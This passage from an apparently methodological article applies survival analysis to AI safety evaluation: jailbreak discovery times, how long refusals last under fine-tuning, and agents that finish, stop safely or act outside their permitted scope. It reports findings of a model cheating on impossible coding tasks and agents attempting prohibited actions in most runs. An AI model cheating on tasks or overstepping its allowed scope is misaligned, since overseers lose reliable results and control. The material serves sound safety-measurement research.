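Restricted mean survival time (RMST) avoids this by averaging only up to a chosen horizon. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that point. For the ten runs and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the area is 1 × 200 + 0.90 × 100 + 0.70 × 200 + 0.56 × 500 = 710, so the behavior lasted an average of 710 of the first 1,000 steps. Since each failure may have happened up to 100 steps before it was detected, the average could be as low as 666. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses RMST to measure the average number of steps before an agent made the claim that ended its episode.

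Talokar and colleagues turn the measure around and add up the area above the curve, which grows when jailbreaks come early:

RMJD = (1 − S(1)) + (1 − S(2)) + … + (1 − S(s_max))

RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery, and s_max is the largest number of strategies allowed. The three models from the opening example had the same ASR after ten steps, but the formula gives 4.0 for A, 2.4 for the model with a constant hazard, and 0.4 for B.

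Both measures depend on the horizon. Talokar and colleagues allow ten strategies for their own attack and five for a rival method, so comparing the two requires a horizon of five. The measures also don't cover what happens after the horizon. B has the best score of the three, but it would do worst after the horizon if its hazard stays at 40%.

### How little one intact run proves

Some developers have reported that their safeguards stayed intact through attacks lasting thousands of steps. Suppose one run goes 10,000 steps without a failure, and assume the hazard h, the chance of failure at each step, is constant. The probability of such a run is (1 − h)^10,000. Setting this to 5% gives h ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000 per step. This is the 95% upper bound on h, because with any larger hazard the run would have failed by step 10,000 more than 95% of the time.

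The corresponding half-life is ln 2 / 0.0003, or about 2,300 steps, so a 10,000-step run without a failure can't rule out a safeguard that fails in half of the remaining runs every 2,300 steps. To show a half-life of at least 10,000 steps with the same confidence, a researcher would need about 43,000 steps without a failure.

Reliability engineers use the same formula in terms of mean life. ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures* gives the lower bound as twice the total test time divided by a chi-square value, which is 5.99 for 95% confidence. For 10,000 steps, the bound is a mean life of about 3,340 steps, which is again a half-life of about 2,300. The bound depends heavily on the confidence level. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, from a software manual, shows that for one unit tested without failure, the lower bound on mean life falls from 19.5 times the length of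 the test at 5% confidence to a third of that length at 95%.

Engineers often treat the 50% level as a best estimate. For a 10,000-step run with no failures, this gives a half-life of exactly 10,000 steps. PTC warns against giving this figure much weight, since it only corresponds to the failure rate at which half of such runs would have no failures.

Adding up test time across units is convenient but risky. ReliaWiki's example has 70 fans that each run for 200 hours without failing, for a total of 14,000 hours. By our calculation, the 95% lower bound on mean life is about 4,700 hours, although no fan ran for more than 200. This bound is valid only if a fan's hazard is the same at hour 4,000 as at hour 100. NIST, the US standards institute, justifies the constant-hazard model for machine parts by noting that most parts spend most of their lives in a long period between early failures and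 wear-out, when the failure rate is flat. Nobody has shown that safety training has such a period. Ten intact runs of 1,000 steps each may give the same formal bound as one run of 10,000, but they provide no evidence about step 5,000. Similarly, 300 prompts in one run of 10,000 steps don't count as 3 million independent prompt-steps.

The US Air Force Institute of Technology's *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice* notes that the bound from a test without failures may be too low to help anyone decide. It recommends a Bayesian analysis, which combines the test with earlier knowledge. Suppose evidence from similar models is worth 20,000 steps without a failure. Adding this to the new run's 10,000 steps raises the lower bound on the half-life from 2,300 to about 6,900 steps. Two thirds of the evidence now comes from the other models, so the researcher has to defend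 the claim that they are similar.

### Choosing the censoring in advance

Researchers testing a language model can decide how long to observe each prompt, unlike in a medical trial, where they can't decide when each patient leaves. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* uses this control. Davidov and three colleagues at the Technion in Israel wanted to predict how many responses a model can give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears.

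For a given prompt, the model generates one response after another, and an automatic judge marks each as safe or unsafe. The time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, is the number of responses generated up to and including the first unsafe one. The prompt and weights stay fixed, so each response has the same probability p of being unsafe. This makes the hazard constant for each prompt by design, although p varies between prompts.

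For some prompts, p is so small that it might take around 100 million responses before an unsafe one becomes likely. Even when p is 1 in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 responses will all be safe. The researchers therefore give each prompt a cap C and stop at the first unsafe response or at the cap, whichever comes first. They choose the caps at random, and the expected sum of the caps must not exceed a total budget B.

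The caps must also be independent of T for a given prompt. An experimenter may choose a high cap because of a prompt's wording, but may not raise it because the responses so far looked borderline. The censoring is then non-informative, and its exact probabilities are known because the experimenter chose them.

The method starts by training a predictor. Davidov and colleagues sample 500 responses for each training prompt and train a small language model to estimate p from the prompt's text. Each estimate of p gives a quantile q(τ), a number of responses that T falls below with probability at most τ:

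q(τ) = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

With p = 0.001 and τ = 10%, this is 106. If the estimate of p is right, there is a 90% chance that the first unsafe response will be number 106 or later.

But the estimate may be wrong, so the next stage corrects it with conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out examples to limit how often a model's predictions fail. For each candidate level τ, the researchers check how often T really falls below q(τ) on n new prompts. Only prompts with a cap of at least q(τ) can take part, because on the others sampling might stop before the question is settled. The estimated error rate is

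α̂(τ) = (1/n) × sum of wᵢ over the prompts with Tᵢ < qᵢ(τ) ≤ Cᵢ

The weight wᵢ is 1 divided by the probability that the prompt's cap would be high enough. A prompt with a 50% chance of a full check counts twice, to make up for similar prompts that did not get one. The method then takes the largest τ for which the estimated error rate is at most 10% at τ and at all lower levels. The quantile at that level is the lower bound for each new prompt. Calculating it takes one call to the predictor and no further sampling.

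Large weights make the result unstable because a few prompts then determine it, but choosing the caps well reduces the weights. A prompt sampled for only part of its target length adds nothing to the estimate, so the method either samples up to the target or skips the prompt. It also trims very long targets to a maximum M. It chooses each prompt's sampling probability to make the average weight as small as the budget allows, which makes the probability inversely proportional to the square root of the target length. For example, suppose two prompts have targets of 100 and 400 responses and the total budget is 300 responses. The method always samples the first and samples the second half the time, for an average weight of 1.5. Sampling each with a 60% chance would use the same number of responses on average but give an average weight of 1.67.

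The guarantee holds for any model, judge or distribution of prompts, however bad the predictor is. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used for calibration, the share of new prompts whose T is at or above the bound will be at least

1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n]

where α is the target error rate and γ the largest possible weight. The last term is an allowance for chance. In the main experiment, n was about 19,900 and γ was 2. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the allowance is 4.4 percentage points by our calculation, so the proven coverage is about 86%, not 90%. With γ = 10 it would be only 72%.

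Davidov and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 artificial prompts with known probabilities. For 90% of them, p was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and for the rest it was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. They tried average budgets from 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt and repeated each test 20 times. The predictor alone missed the 90% target. A simpler method, which set caps at random without regard to the prompt, covered far too few prompts at small budgets and too many at large ones. The optimized method stayed close to the target and varied least. As the budget grew, its bounds approached those from calibration with unlimited sampling.

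The main experiment used 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for measuring toxic language. Llama 3.2 1B received the first half of each sentence and completed it. The classifier Detoxify marked completions as unsafe if their toxicity score was above 0.5. The researchers used half of the prompts for training, 10% for validation, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing, and generated about 30 million responses. Over five repetitions, the optimized method again came close to 90% with little variation. The predictor alone was too conservative, and random caps again gave invalid bounds at small budgets. Calibration took about four minutes on six graphics processors with a budget of 10 responses per prompt, and 1.8 hours on four processors with a budget of 1,200. These times exclude training, which needed about 25 million responses, at 500 for each of roughly 50,000 prompts.

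The method trims targets at M, so no bound can exceed M. With γ = 2, M is twice the average budget, so by our calculation the highest possible bound is 20 responses when the average budget is 10, and 2,400 when it is 1,200. This ceiling is the same for a prompt that would stay safe for 5,000 responses as for one that would stay safe for a million.

The 90% coverage is also an average over all prompts. A company can't expect the same coverage if it selects only the prompts with the highest bounds, which is probably what it would most like to do. The guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts, and it applies to the judge's verdicts, which may differ from human ones.

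*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) extends this work with a censoring rule that adapts under a computing budget. It notes that censoring hides errors in the predicted bounds. If a run stops at step 50 and its predicted bound was 80, we can't tell whether the prediction was right.

The calibration stage does not need a constant hazard, so in principle it could also bound how long refusals last under fine-tuning. But 50 calibration runs are too few for a useful guarantee. With γ = 2 and the same confidence as before, the allowance for chance is 88 percentage points, so a bound with 90% nominal coverage would have a proven coverage of about 2%.

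## Separating the different ways a safety behavior can end

A run that stops because the researcher has used up the compute budget is censored, since the model could still fail after observation stops. A run may also stop because something has happened to the model that rules out the failure under study, which statisticians call a competing risk. For example, a fine-tuned model that produces only gibberish can no longer give a usable answer to a harmful request.

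### Which endings compete

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They had two other language models label every answer to a harmful request as refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent. A deflection is a safe answer that is no longer a refusal, such as a lecture or a harmless alternative. A search for refusal phrases would usually miss it.

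Their main measure is the share of answers labelled as compliance, so a model that lapses into nonsense scores as well as one that refuses. Llama Guard made the opposite error when it marked meaningless answers as unsafe after training on ARC. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports each model's failure rate under three definitions. The strict one counts only harmful answers, the medium one adds other answers that do not refuse, and the broad one also adds gibberish. Comparing the three rates shows how the definition affects the result, but not which ending came first.

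Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) distinguishes runs that end with the agent finishing the task, stopping safely, or acting outside the permitted scope. An agent stops safely if it declares the task impossible or hands it to a person, and then takes no further action.

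A company can also withdraw a deployed model. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures in real applications, found that 12% of incidents led to a complete shutdown and 19% to a patch. A shutdown that follows the failure under study is not a competing event. But a company may withdraw a model for insulting customers before the failure under study has had time to occur. Treating that model as censored would probably make the censoring informative.

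Some changes in a model's behavior are intermediate stages. A model that deflects a request at step 100 may comply with it at step 200. Deflection counts as an ending if researchers are measuring the time to the first departure from refusal, but if they are measuring the time to harmful compliance, they should keep observing the prompt after a deflection. Incoherence can also be temporary, in which case researchers need a multi-state model or a rule that only the first ending counts.

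### Cause-specific hazard and cumulative incidence

Let T be the time of the first ending and J its cause. The cause-specific hazard is the chance of ending from cause k at the next step, given that no ending of any kind has happened so far:

h_k(t) = P(T = t and J = k, given T ≥ t)

The hazards of all causes add up to the total hazard h(t), and S(t) is the probability of being intact after step t. The cumulative incidence of cause k is the probability of having ended from that cause by time t, with the other causes present:

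F_k(t) = S(0) × h_k(1) + S(1) × h_k(2) + … + S(t − 1) × h_k(t)

Each term is the probability that a unit stays intact until just before a step and then ends from cause k at that step. S(0) is 1 because every unit starts intact.

Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 10% hazard of compliance and a 10% hazard of incoherence per interval. In each interval, the safety behavior ends on 20% of the prompts where it was still intact and continues on the other 80%.

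| Interval | Intact at the start | Comply in this interval | Complied so far | Estimate if incoherence counts as censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 80 | 18.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 640 | 64 | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 410 | 41 | 33.6% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 134 | 13 | 44.6% | 65.1% |

After ten intervals, 44.6% of prompts have complied, 44.6% have become incoherent, and 10.7% are intact. The share that has complied can never exceed 50%, because half of all endings are due to incoherence. A researcher who saw only the compliance curve might think it flattens because the hazard of compliance is falling, although that hazard is 10% throughout.

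When hazards are constant, the sum simplifies to

F_k(t) = (h_k / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^t]

The first factor is the cause's share of all endings, and the second is the probability that any ending has happened yet, so the same share can give very different cumulative incidences. Bouke points out that two causes with hazards of 1% per attempt each have a cumulative incidence of about 9% after ten attempts, even though each accounts for half of all endings.

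### The Aalen–Johansen estimator

Real data also include censored runs. To handle them, the Aalen–Johansen estimator replaces each hazard in the sum with the number of endings from cause k divided by the number of runs at risk, and multiplies this by the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability that the behavior was still intact just before. Therneau, Crowson and Atkinson (2024), in *Multi-state models and competing risks*, show that with a single kind of ending the Aalen–Johansen estimator reduces to the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

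In the Kaplan–Meier example, four of the ten fine-tuning runs failed, at steps 200, 300, 300 and 500. Suppose the failure at step 200 and one of those at step 300 were incoherence, and the other two were compliance. At step 300, nine runs were at risk and estimated survival just before was 0.90, so the compliance failure adds 0.90 × 1/9, or 0.10, to the cumulative incidence of compliance. At step 500, five runs were at risk and survival just before was 0.70, so the second compliance failure adds 0.70 × 1/5, or 0.14, for a total of 0.24. The cumulative incidence of incoherence is 0.20, and the estimated probability that the behavior is still intact is 0.56, so the three sum to 1. If we instead treat the incoherent runs as censored, the estimate for compliance rises to 0.29.

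Therneau and colleagues warn that the estimator does not account for interval censoring. When a failure has several possible causes, wide gaps between checkpoints can also lead evaluators to record the wrong one. For example, if a model starts to comply at step 220 and becomes incoherent at step 280, a test at step 300 finds only the incoherence.

Medical records contain similar cases. Therneau and colleagues use the example of a study of 1,384 patients with a blood disorder. Nine had a cancer diagnosis and a death recorded in the same month, partly because doctors discovered some cancers at autopsy. The analysis counted the cancer as coming first, which is reasonable because it must have been present before death. Compliance and incoherence have no fixed order, so a researcher would have to test checkpoints in between to find out which came first.

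### What the censored estimate means

The 65.1% in the example is the share of prompts that would have complied within ten intervals if incoherence could not happen and the hazard of compliance stayed the same. This assumes that the causes are independent, meaning that the prompts lost to incoherence would otherwise have had the same later hazard of compliance as the prompts that stayed intact.

The independence assumption may not hold under fine-tuning, because large weight changes may damage both refusal and fluency. The prompts that became incoherent might therefore have been the likeliest to comply. Without the assumption, the answer could be anywhere from 44.6%, if none of the incoherent prompts would have complied, to 89.3%, if all of them would have. Data on first endings alone can't narrow this range. *Estimating causal effects in the presence of competing events using regression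 standardisation* explains that an estimate of risk with the other cause eliminated has to adjust for the common causes of both events. The learning rate is an obvious candidate for a common cause here.

The censored estimates can also add up to more than 100%. In the example, compliance and incoherence would each have a probability of 65.1%, or 130% together, although no prompt can have both as its first ending.

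Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, measured the bias in 16,237 patients hospitalized with heart failure. Treating deaths from other causes as censored gave a five-year risk of cardiovascular death of 43.0%, while the cumulative incidence was 36.8%. They advise taking the problem seriously once competing events exceed about 10%.

Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, prove that the overestimate divided by the higher figure equals the probability that a competing event came first, among units that would otherwise have failed by a given time. In our example this is (65.1 − 44.6) / 65.1, or 31%. The proof compares the cumulative incidence with the true risk in the absence of other causes. The censored estimate matches that risk only if the causes are independent. The mistake is common even in medicine, where the correct method is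 decades old. They cite a review of 100 publications, nearly half of which used Kaplan–Meier estimates despite competing risks, and a third of those overstated the risk by more than 10%.

Therneau and colleagues object to asking what would happen without other causes of death, since nobody will live in such a world. The objection is weaker for language models, because researchers can sometimes remove a competing cause. An attacker who wants usable harmful answers will probably adjust the fine-tuning to avoid incoherence, so a safety team has good reason to ask what would happen without incoherence. The better way to find out is to fine-tune with settings that keep the answers coherent and measure compliance directly. Those settings may also change the hazard of compliance, and researchers can't measure that change by reanalyzing the original runs.

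### Choosing a regression

Regression can estimate how a learning rate, a dataset or a defense changes the risk. Cause-specific regression models the hazard among units that are still intact, so it is suited to studying what drives a particular ending. To estimate how likely an outcome is by a given time, researchers can use Fine–Gray regression, published in 1999, which models cumulative incidence.

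A researcher can fit a cause-specific model to checkpoint data with ordinary logistic regression. Each row is one prompt at one checkpoint it reached with the safety behavior intact, and the outcome is whether the model complied. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses this kind of model for a single event, with a separate baseline for every step. For several causes, *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (2025) describes fitting either one logistic regression per cause or a multinomial regression for all causes together. Separate fits are simpler, but their hazards can add up to more than 100%. *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (2023) also notes that, in discrete time, the likelihood does not split into a separate part for each cause. The multinomial model avoids both problems.

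Once a prompt's safety behavior ends from another cause, a cause-specific regression removes the prompt from the data, as it would a censored prompt. This is valid because the hazard concerns only prompts whose safety behavior is still intact. Researchers make an error when they convert one cause's hazard into a probability without using the hazards of the other causes.

Fine–Gray regression uses the subdistribution hazard, which is the chance of complying at the next step among all prompts that haven't complied, including those that are already incoherent and can no longer comply. Counting them ties the result directly to the share of prompts that will have complied by a given time.

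Suppose a defense doubles the hazard of incoherence from 10% to 20% per interval and leaves the hazard of compliance at 10%. A cause-specific regression would correctly show no effect on compliance. But after ten intervals, only 32.4% of prompts would have complied instead of 44.6%, and a Fine–Gray regression would show this difference. The defense makes compliance less likely only because it makes the model incoherent more often. Austin and colleagues found the same pattern in their patients. Cancer had almost no effect on the cause-specific hazard of cardiac death, with a ratio of 0.96, but the subdistribution hazard ratio was 0.82. Cancer raised the hazard of death from other causes by 85%, which left fewer patients to die of heart disease.

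The subdistribution hazard is also a poor tool for testing whether a hazard is constant. In the original example, the hazard of compliance among intact prompts is constant, but the subdistribution hazard falls from 10% in the first interval to 2.4% in the tenth because incoherent prompts accumulate in the denominator.

Statisticians disagree about how much to use Fine–Gray regression. Austin and colleagues recommend it for predicting an individual patient's outcome. Therneau and colleagues prefer to estimate the hazard of every cause and calculate the cumulative incidences from those hazards. They object that Fine–Gray models for different causes can be inconsistent with each other. In their example, the models predict that more than 100% of patients diagnosed at age 80 will have developed cancer or died within 30 years.

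Their approach seems better for studies of safety training because it can show whether a defense protects refusals or merely damages the model. Modelling cumulative incidence directly may still give more accurate predictions. Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026), in *The Loss or the Architecture*, found that neural networks trained this way did better than networks trained on hazards across ten tabular datasets with competing risks. However, each dataset had more than 1,000 samples, and few fine-tuning studies have close to 1,000 runs.

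### Agents that finish, stop or overstep

Bouke applies the discrete formula to agents, measuring time in attempts. A run that reaches its attempt limit without an ending is right-censored. If the environment blocks an action outside the permitted scope, the run continues, but the researcher records the attempt. A monitor that can shut the agent down adds a fourth possible ending.

The hazard of acting out of scope is then a product:

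e = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries such an action at a given attempt, and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in only 41%. An evaluation that records only completed actions would miss half of the runs in which the model tried. The separation isn't perfect, because an agent's willingness to try may depend on what the environment offers and what it has already blocked.

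Safe stopping matters even when it doesn't change e, the chance that an agent acts out of scope at each attempt. Suppose an agent has an impossible task and e is 1%. If it never stops, the probability that it has acted out of scope reaches 63% after 100 attempts. If it also has a 9% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, that probability never exceeds 10%. The difference is small in short runs. To keep the probability below 5%, a developer could allow five attempts without safe stopping and six with it.

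A test that doesn't record safe stops separately can therefore be hard to interpret. When ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of impossible coding tasks, gave GPT-5 the option of flagging a task for a person, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The option may have led the model to stop before it cheated, or made it less inclined to cheat at all. The benchmark did not record flags as a separate outcome, so its published rates don't show which happened.

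Bouke sets out three conditions for estimating these hazards from logs:

- The limit on attempts must be fixed in advance and not depend on how the run is going.
- The chance that the environment lets an out-of-scope action succeed must be known or controlled, so that the agent's tendency to try can be separated from it.
- The definition of an attempt must be fixed in advance and stay the same across conditions.

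Evaluations should also state whether the agent is told its attempt limit. An agent told that it has two attempts left may behave differently, so hazards measured under one limit may not apply under another.

Bouke then checked 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 against these requirements:

| What the evaluation recorded | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
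| Safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these as separate outcomes | 20 |
| No distinction between using up the budget and failing | 79 |
| No statement of whether the agent knew its budget | 90 |

The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time, so their hazards would not be comparable even if all of them reported hazards. Only 26 released step-by-step records. Bouke judged that the hazard of acting out of scope could be recovered from 11 of these and the hazard of safe stopping from three. No evaluation reported every field needed for the full analysis.

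These counts depend on one person's reading of sometimes vague papers. A second reader checked 30 evaluations without seeing the first reader's answers. The two agreed 87% of the time on whether an evaluation recorded safe stopping, but only 73–77% of the time on questions such as whether it separated budget exhaustion from failure. A third pass over 50 evaluations changed 108 of the 550 original answers, or 20% (our calculation). The figure of 79 also includes evaluations that did not mention the distinction, some of which may have made it in their unpublished data.

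These doubts do not change the main findings. Counting every partial or unclear case in the evaluations' favor raises the number that recorded safe stopping from 26 to 38, still fewer than half, and no evaluation with step-by-step records meets all the conditions. The sample is not random, so the counts describe only the evaluations that Bouke found.

### Competing risks in language models so far

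The nearest application to language models concerns mathematics. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, treated correct and incorrect answers as competing endings and measured time in output tokens. They gave 2,787 competition problems to ten model configurations, ten times each, and counted answers that reached the 4,096-token limit as censored. The weaker models mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while most of the stronger ones failed more often by running out of tokens.

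The hazard of a correct answer rose early and then fell for every model. Even so, Jiang and colleagues improved their predictions for new problems less by letting the hazards vary over time (3.0% over constant hazards) than by including information about the problem (6.4%), at least for this task and this measure of error.

Two searches of arXiv for competing-risks analyses of language models, up to early December 2026, found none that studied fine-tuned models, though neither search targeted fine-tuning, so they could have missed one. Cao and colleagues have collected much of the data such an analysis would need. They labelled the different endings and, for one random seed per model, tested checkpoints during the 200 training steps. But their paper reports compliance rates, which do not show when a model first stopped refusing each prompt or what kind of answer replaced the refusal.

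Such an analysis would also have to account for labeling errors. The two judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases after fine-tuning that trained only a small set of added weights, but in only 93.3% after fine-tuning of all the weights, which made the answers less fluent. If a judge mistakes incoherent answers for compliant ones, the estimated hazard of compliance will be too high, though the total hazard will stay the same.

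## Testing whether the hazard is constant

Once researchers have lifetimes for a clearly defined failure, they can test whether the hazard rose, fell or stayed level during the observed period. They usually fit several standard survival curves and compare how well each matches the data. A falling hazard is the hardest result to interpret, because differences among the prompts can produce one even if the hazard for each prompt is constant.

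### Four survival curves

| Model | Survival S(t) | Hazard h(t) | Direction of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−λt) | λ | Constant |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/s)^k) | (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1) | Falls if k < 1, constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1 |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/m)^β) | (β/t) × (1 − S(t)) | Falls if β ≤ 1, rises and then falls if β > 1 |
| Piecewise constant | exp(−H(t)), where H(t) adds up λⱼ × time spent in each interval j | λⱼ during interval j | Any pattern, in steps |

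The exponential model has one parameter, the hazard λ. The Weibull has two, a shape k and a scale s, which is the time at which 37% of units are still intact. The log-logistic also has two, the median lifetime m and β, which sets how steeply survival falls. According to the course notes *Parametric Survival Distributions*, the Weibull is the most widely used parametric model because it is flexible and works well for comparing groups.

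The piecewise-constant model divides the clock into intervals and gives each its own hazard. When researchers know the exact failure times, they estimate each hazard by dividing the number of failures in the interval by the total time units spent at risk in it. The model is a useful check on the exponential, which gives a single average hazard even when the real hazard varies. The lifelines software guide *Piecewise Exponential models and creating custom models* shows an exponential curve missing the pattern in a dataset with 156 failures for this reason.

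### Running the test

Suppose a model refuses 200 harmful prompts before fine-tuning, and a researcher tests them again at steps 10, 20, 40 and 80. The researcher first estimates survival at each checkpoint and converts it to the cumulative hazard, H(t) = −ln S(t). (With censored runs, the survival estimates would come from the Kaplan–Meier or Turnbull estimator.)

The next step is to plot ln H(t) against ln t. For a Weibull curve, H(t) = (t/s)^k, so

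ln H(t) = k × ln t − k × ln s

This is a straight line whose slope is the shape k. A constant hazard gives a slope of 1, because doubling the time doubles H.

| Step | Prompts intact | H(t) | Slope since the previous test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 164 | 0.198 | – |
| 20 | 148 | 0.301 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 126 | 0.462 | 0.62 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.693 | 0.59 |

The points lie close to a line with a slope of about 0.6, so each doubling of the time raises H by only about half. A Weibull curve with a falling hazard therefore describes these data well. A bend in the line would have suggested a different curve. *Predictors of mortality among neonates in Lusaka, Zambia* uses the same plot to check a Weibull model of newborn deaths.

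The plot does not show whether chance could explain the slope, so the researcher compares likelihoods. A model's likelihood is the probability of the observed data under that model, and fitting means choosing the parameters that maximize it. The best exponential curve has a hazard of 0.94% per step and predicts 18 failures by step 10, half the 36 that occurred. Its log-likelihood is −285.0, compared with −273.1 for the best Weibull curve.

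The exponential is a Weibull with k fixed at 1, so a likelihood-ratio test can compare them. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 23.8. If the hazard were constant, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects a constant hazard. But the test treats the 200 prompts as independent. If they all come from one fine-tuning run and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 11. As a rough correction, dividing the statistic by the design effect gives 2.2, which is not significant.

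The Akaike information criterion (AIC) can compare the exponential and log-logistic models, but the likelihood-ratio test can't, because the log-logistic does not include the exponential as a special case. The AIC equals twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower values are better.

| Model | Parameters | AIC | Predicted intact at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
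| Exponential | 1 | 571.9 | less than 0.01% |
| Weibull | 2 | 550.2 | 4% |
| Log-logistic | 2 | 550.3 | 14% |
| Piecewise constant, four intervals | 4 | 554.1 | 0.2%, if the last hazard continues |

*Incidence and predictors of mortality among low birth weight neonates*, a study of Ethiopian newborns, shows a similar gap in real data. The Weibull model had a higher log-likelihood than the exponential (−574.1 versus −585.0) and a lower AIC (1,196.3 versus 1,216.1). The study also checked the Weibull with Cox–Snell residuals, which are the fitted values of H at each unit's last observed time. If the model is right, they behave like lifetimes with a constant hazard of 1. *Survival Analysis Part III* warns that censoring makes most survival residuals hard to interpret, so they are better used to supplement the other tests.

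The last step is to check the curve against data not used to fit it. In the example, the Weibull and log-logistic curves have almost the same AIC, but their predictions for step 1,000 differ by a factor of three. A new test at step 160 would hardly help to choose between them, because they predict that 35% and 38% of prompts will be intact, and the standard error with 200 prompts is over three percentage points. The researcher would have to test much later. Holding out some prompts or runs is also useful, but it only checks whether the curve fits new ones over the same period. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four models of AI progress fitted the existing data equally well but made very different predictions about the future.

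These tests are limited by the number of checkpoints. Measuring ASR only before and after fine-tuning gives one value of H, and every curve in the table can pass through it. Two checkpoints after the start give a slope, which shows whether H grew in proportion to time. But a Weibull curve can pass exactly through any two increasing values of H, which leaves no data to test whether the hazard followed that curve. A slope of 1 between steps 100 and 200 could also come from two bursts of failures, one just before each test. Testing the shape against an unrestricted alternative takes at least three checkpoints after the start, and preferably many more.

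### How constant hazards produce a falling one

Suppose an attacker tries each of 1,000 prompts repeatedly on a model with fixed weights. Half of the prompts are weak and have a 30% chance of failing on each try. The other half are strong and have a 1% chance.

| Try | Weak prompts intact before it | Strong prompts intact before it | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 350 | 495 | 13.0% |
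| 4 | 172 | 485 | 8.6% |
| 6 | 84 | 475 | 5.4% |
| 11 | 14 | 452 | 1.9% |
| 21 | fewer than 1 | 409 | 1.0% |

The pooled hazard falls by a factor of eight between the first try and the eleventh, although no prompt becomes any harder to break. Writing w(t) for the share of weak prompts among those still intact,

pooled h(t) = w(t) × 30% + (1 − w(t)) × 1%

Because the weak prompts fail first, their share of the remaining prompts, w, falls from 50% at the first try to 3% by the eleventh. A plot of ln H against ln t would have a slope of about 0.66 between the first and tenth tries. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that refusals grow sturdier over time.

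The same thing happens with any mixture of units with different constant hazards. In continuous time, the pooled hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazards among the units still intact. It stops falling only when all remaining units have the same hazard.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes this effect in human populations. The rate at which released prisoners reoffend declines with time since release, but this does not prove that any individual becomes less likely to reoffend, because some may have reformed before release and others not at all. Mixing such groups can also hide a rising hazard. In one example, 95% of a population have a steadily rising hazard and 5% are immune. The pooled hazard rises at first and then falls as the susceptible members run out.

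When hazards vary continuously instead of falling into two groups, statisticians often multiply a common hazard r by a frailty Z, a number that differs between units. If Z follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance v, averaging exp(−Zrt) over all units gives

S(t) = (1 + v r t)^(−1/v)

and therefore

h(t) = r / (1 + v r t)

With v = 0, there is no heterogeneity and the pooled hazard stays at r. With r = 5% per step and v = 1, the pooled hazard falls to 2.5% at step 20 and 0.5% at step 180, even though each unit's hazard is constant. The survival curve for v = 1 is exactly log-logistic with β = 1. Zhao shows more generally that a mixture of constant hazards can always produce a log-logistic curve with β up to 1, so no amount of data on the pooled curve could rule out such a mixture.

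Some prompts may never fail. If a share c is immune and the rest have a constant hazard λ, then

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × exp(−λt)

If a fraction c of prompts is immune, survival levels off at c and the pooled hazard falls toward zero. For example, suppose 60% of prompts are immune and the others fail at 5% per step. The pooled hazard is 2% at the first step and 0.26% at the fiftieth. A Weibull curve fitted to these data would wrongly predict that survival eventually reaches zero.

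A level stretch in the data does not prove immunity either. If 60 prompts stay intact for 100 further steps, the bound for runs without failures still allows a half-life of about 1,400 steps, even if the prompts are independent.

### Separating mixing from real change

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test each unit repeatedly. When the weights are fixed and every attempt starts in a new conversation, they can keep trying a prompt after its first failure. In the example above, the average failure rate over all 1,000 prompts would stay at 15.5% on every try, because the weak prompts would remain in the average. If the rate fell, the prompts themselves would have become harder to break. A study that stops at the first jailbreak can't check this.

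Fine-tuning changes the weights, so each prompt has only one first failure per run. Researchers can instead repeat the run with different random seeds and follow the same prompts. Zhao derives a simple relation for this situation. If each prompt has a Weibull hazard with shape k, and prompts differ only by a constant multiplier, then

probability that a prompt is intact at time t in both runs = S(2^(1/k) × t)

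With constant hazards, the share of prompts intact in both of two runs at time t should equal the share intact in a single run at time 2t. Suppose the weak and strong prompts above face fine-tuning steps instead of attack attempts, with the same hazards. After ten steps, 46.6% are intact in a single run and 40.9% are intact in both, which is also the share intact in a single run after 20 steps. If each prompt's own hazard fell over time with a Weibull shape of 0.5, the single-run share would take 40 steps to match the ten-step share for both runs. If the hazard rose with a shape of 2, it would take about 14.

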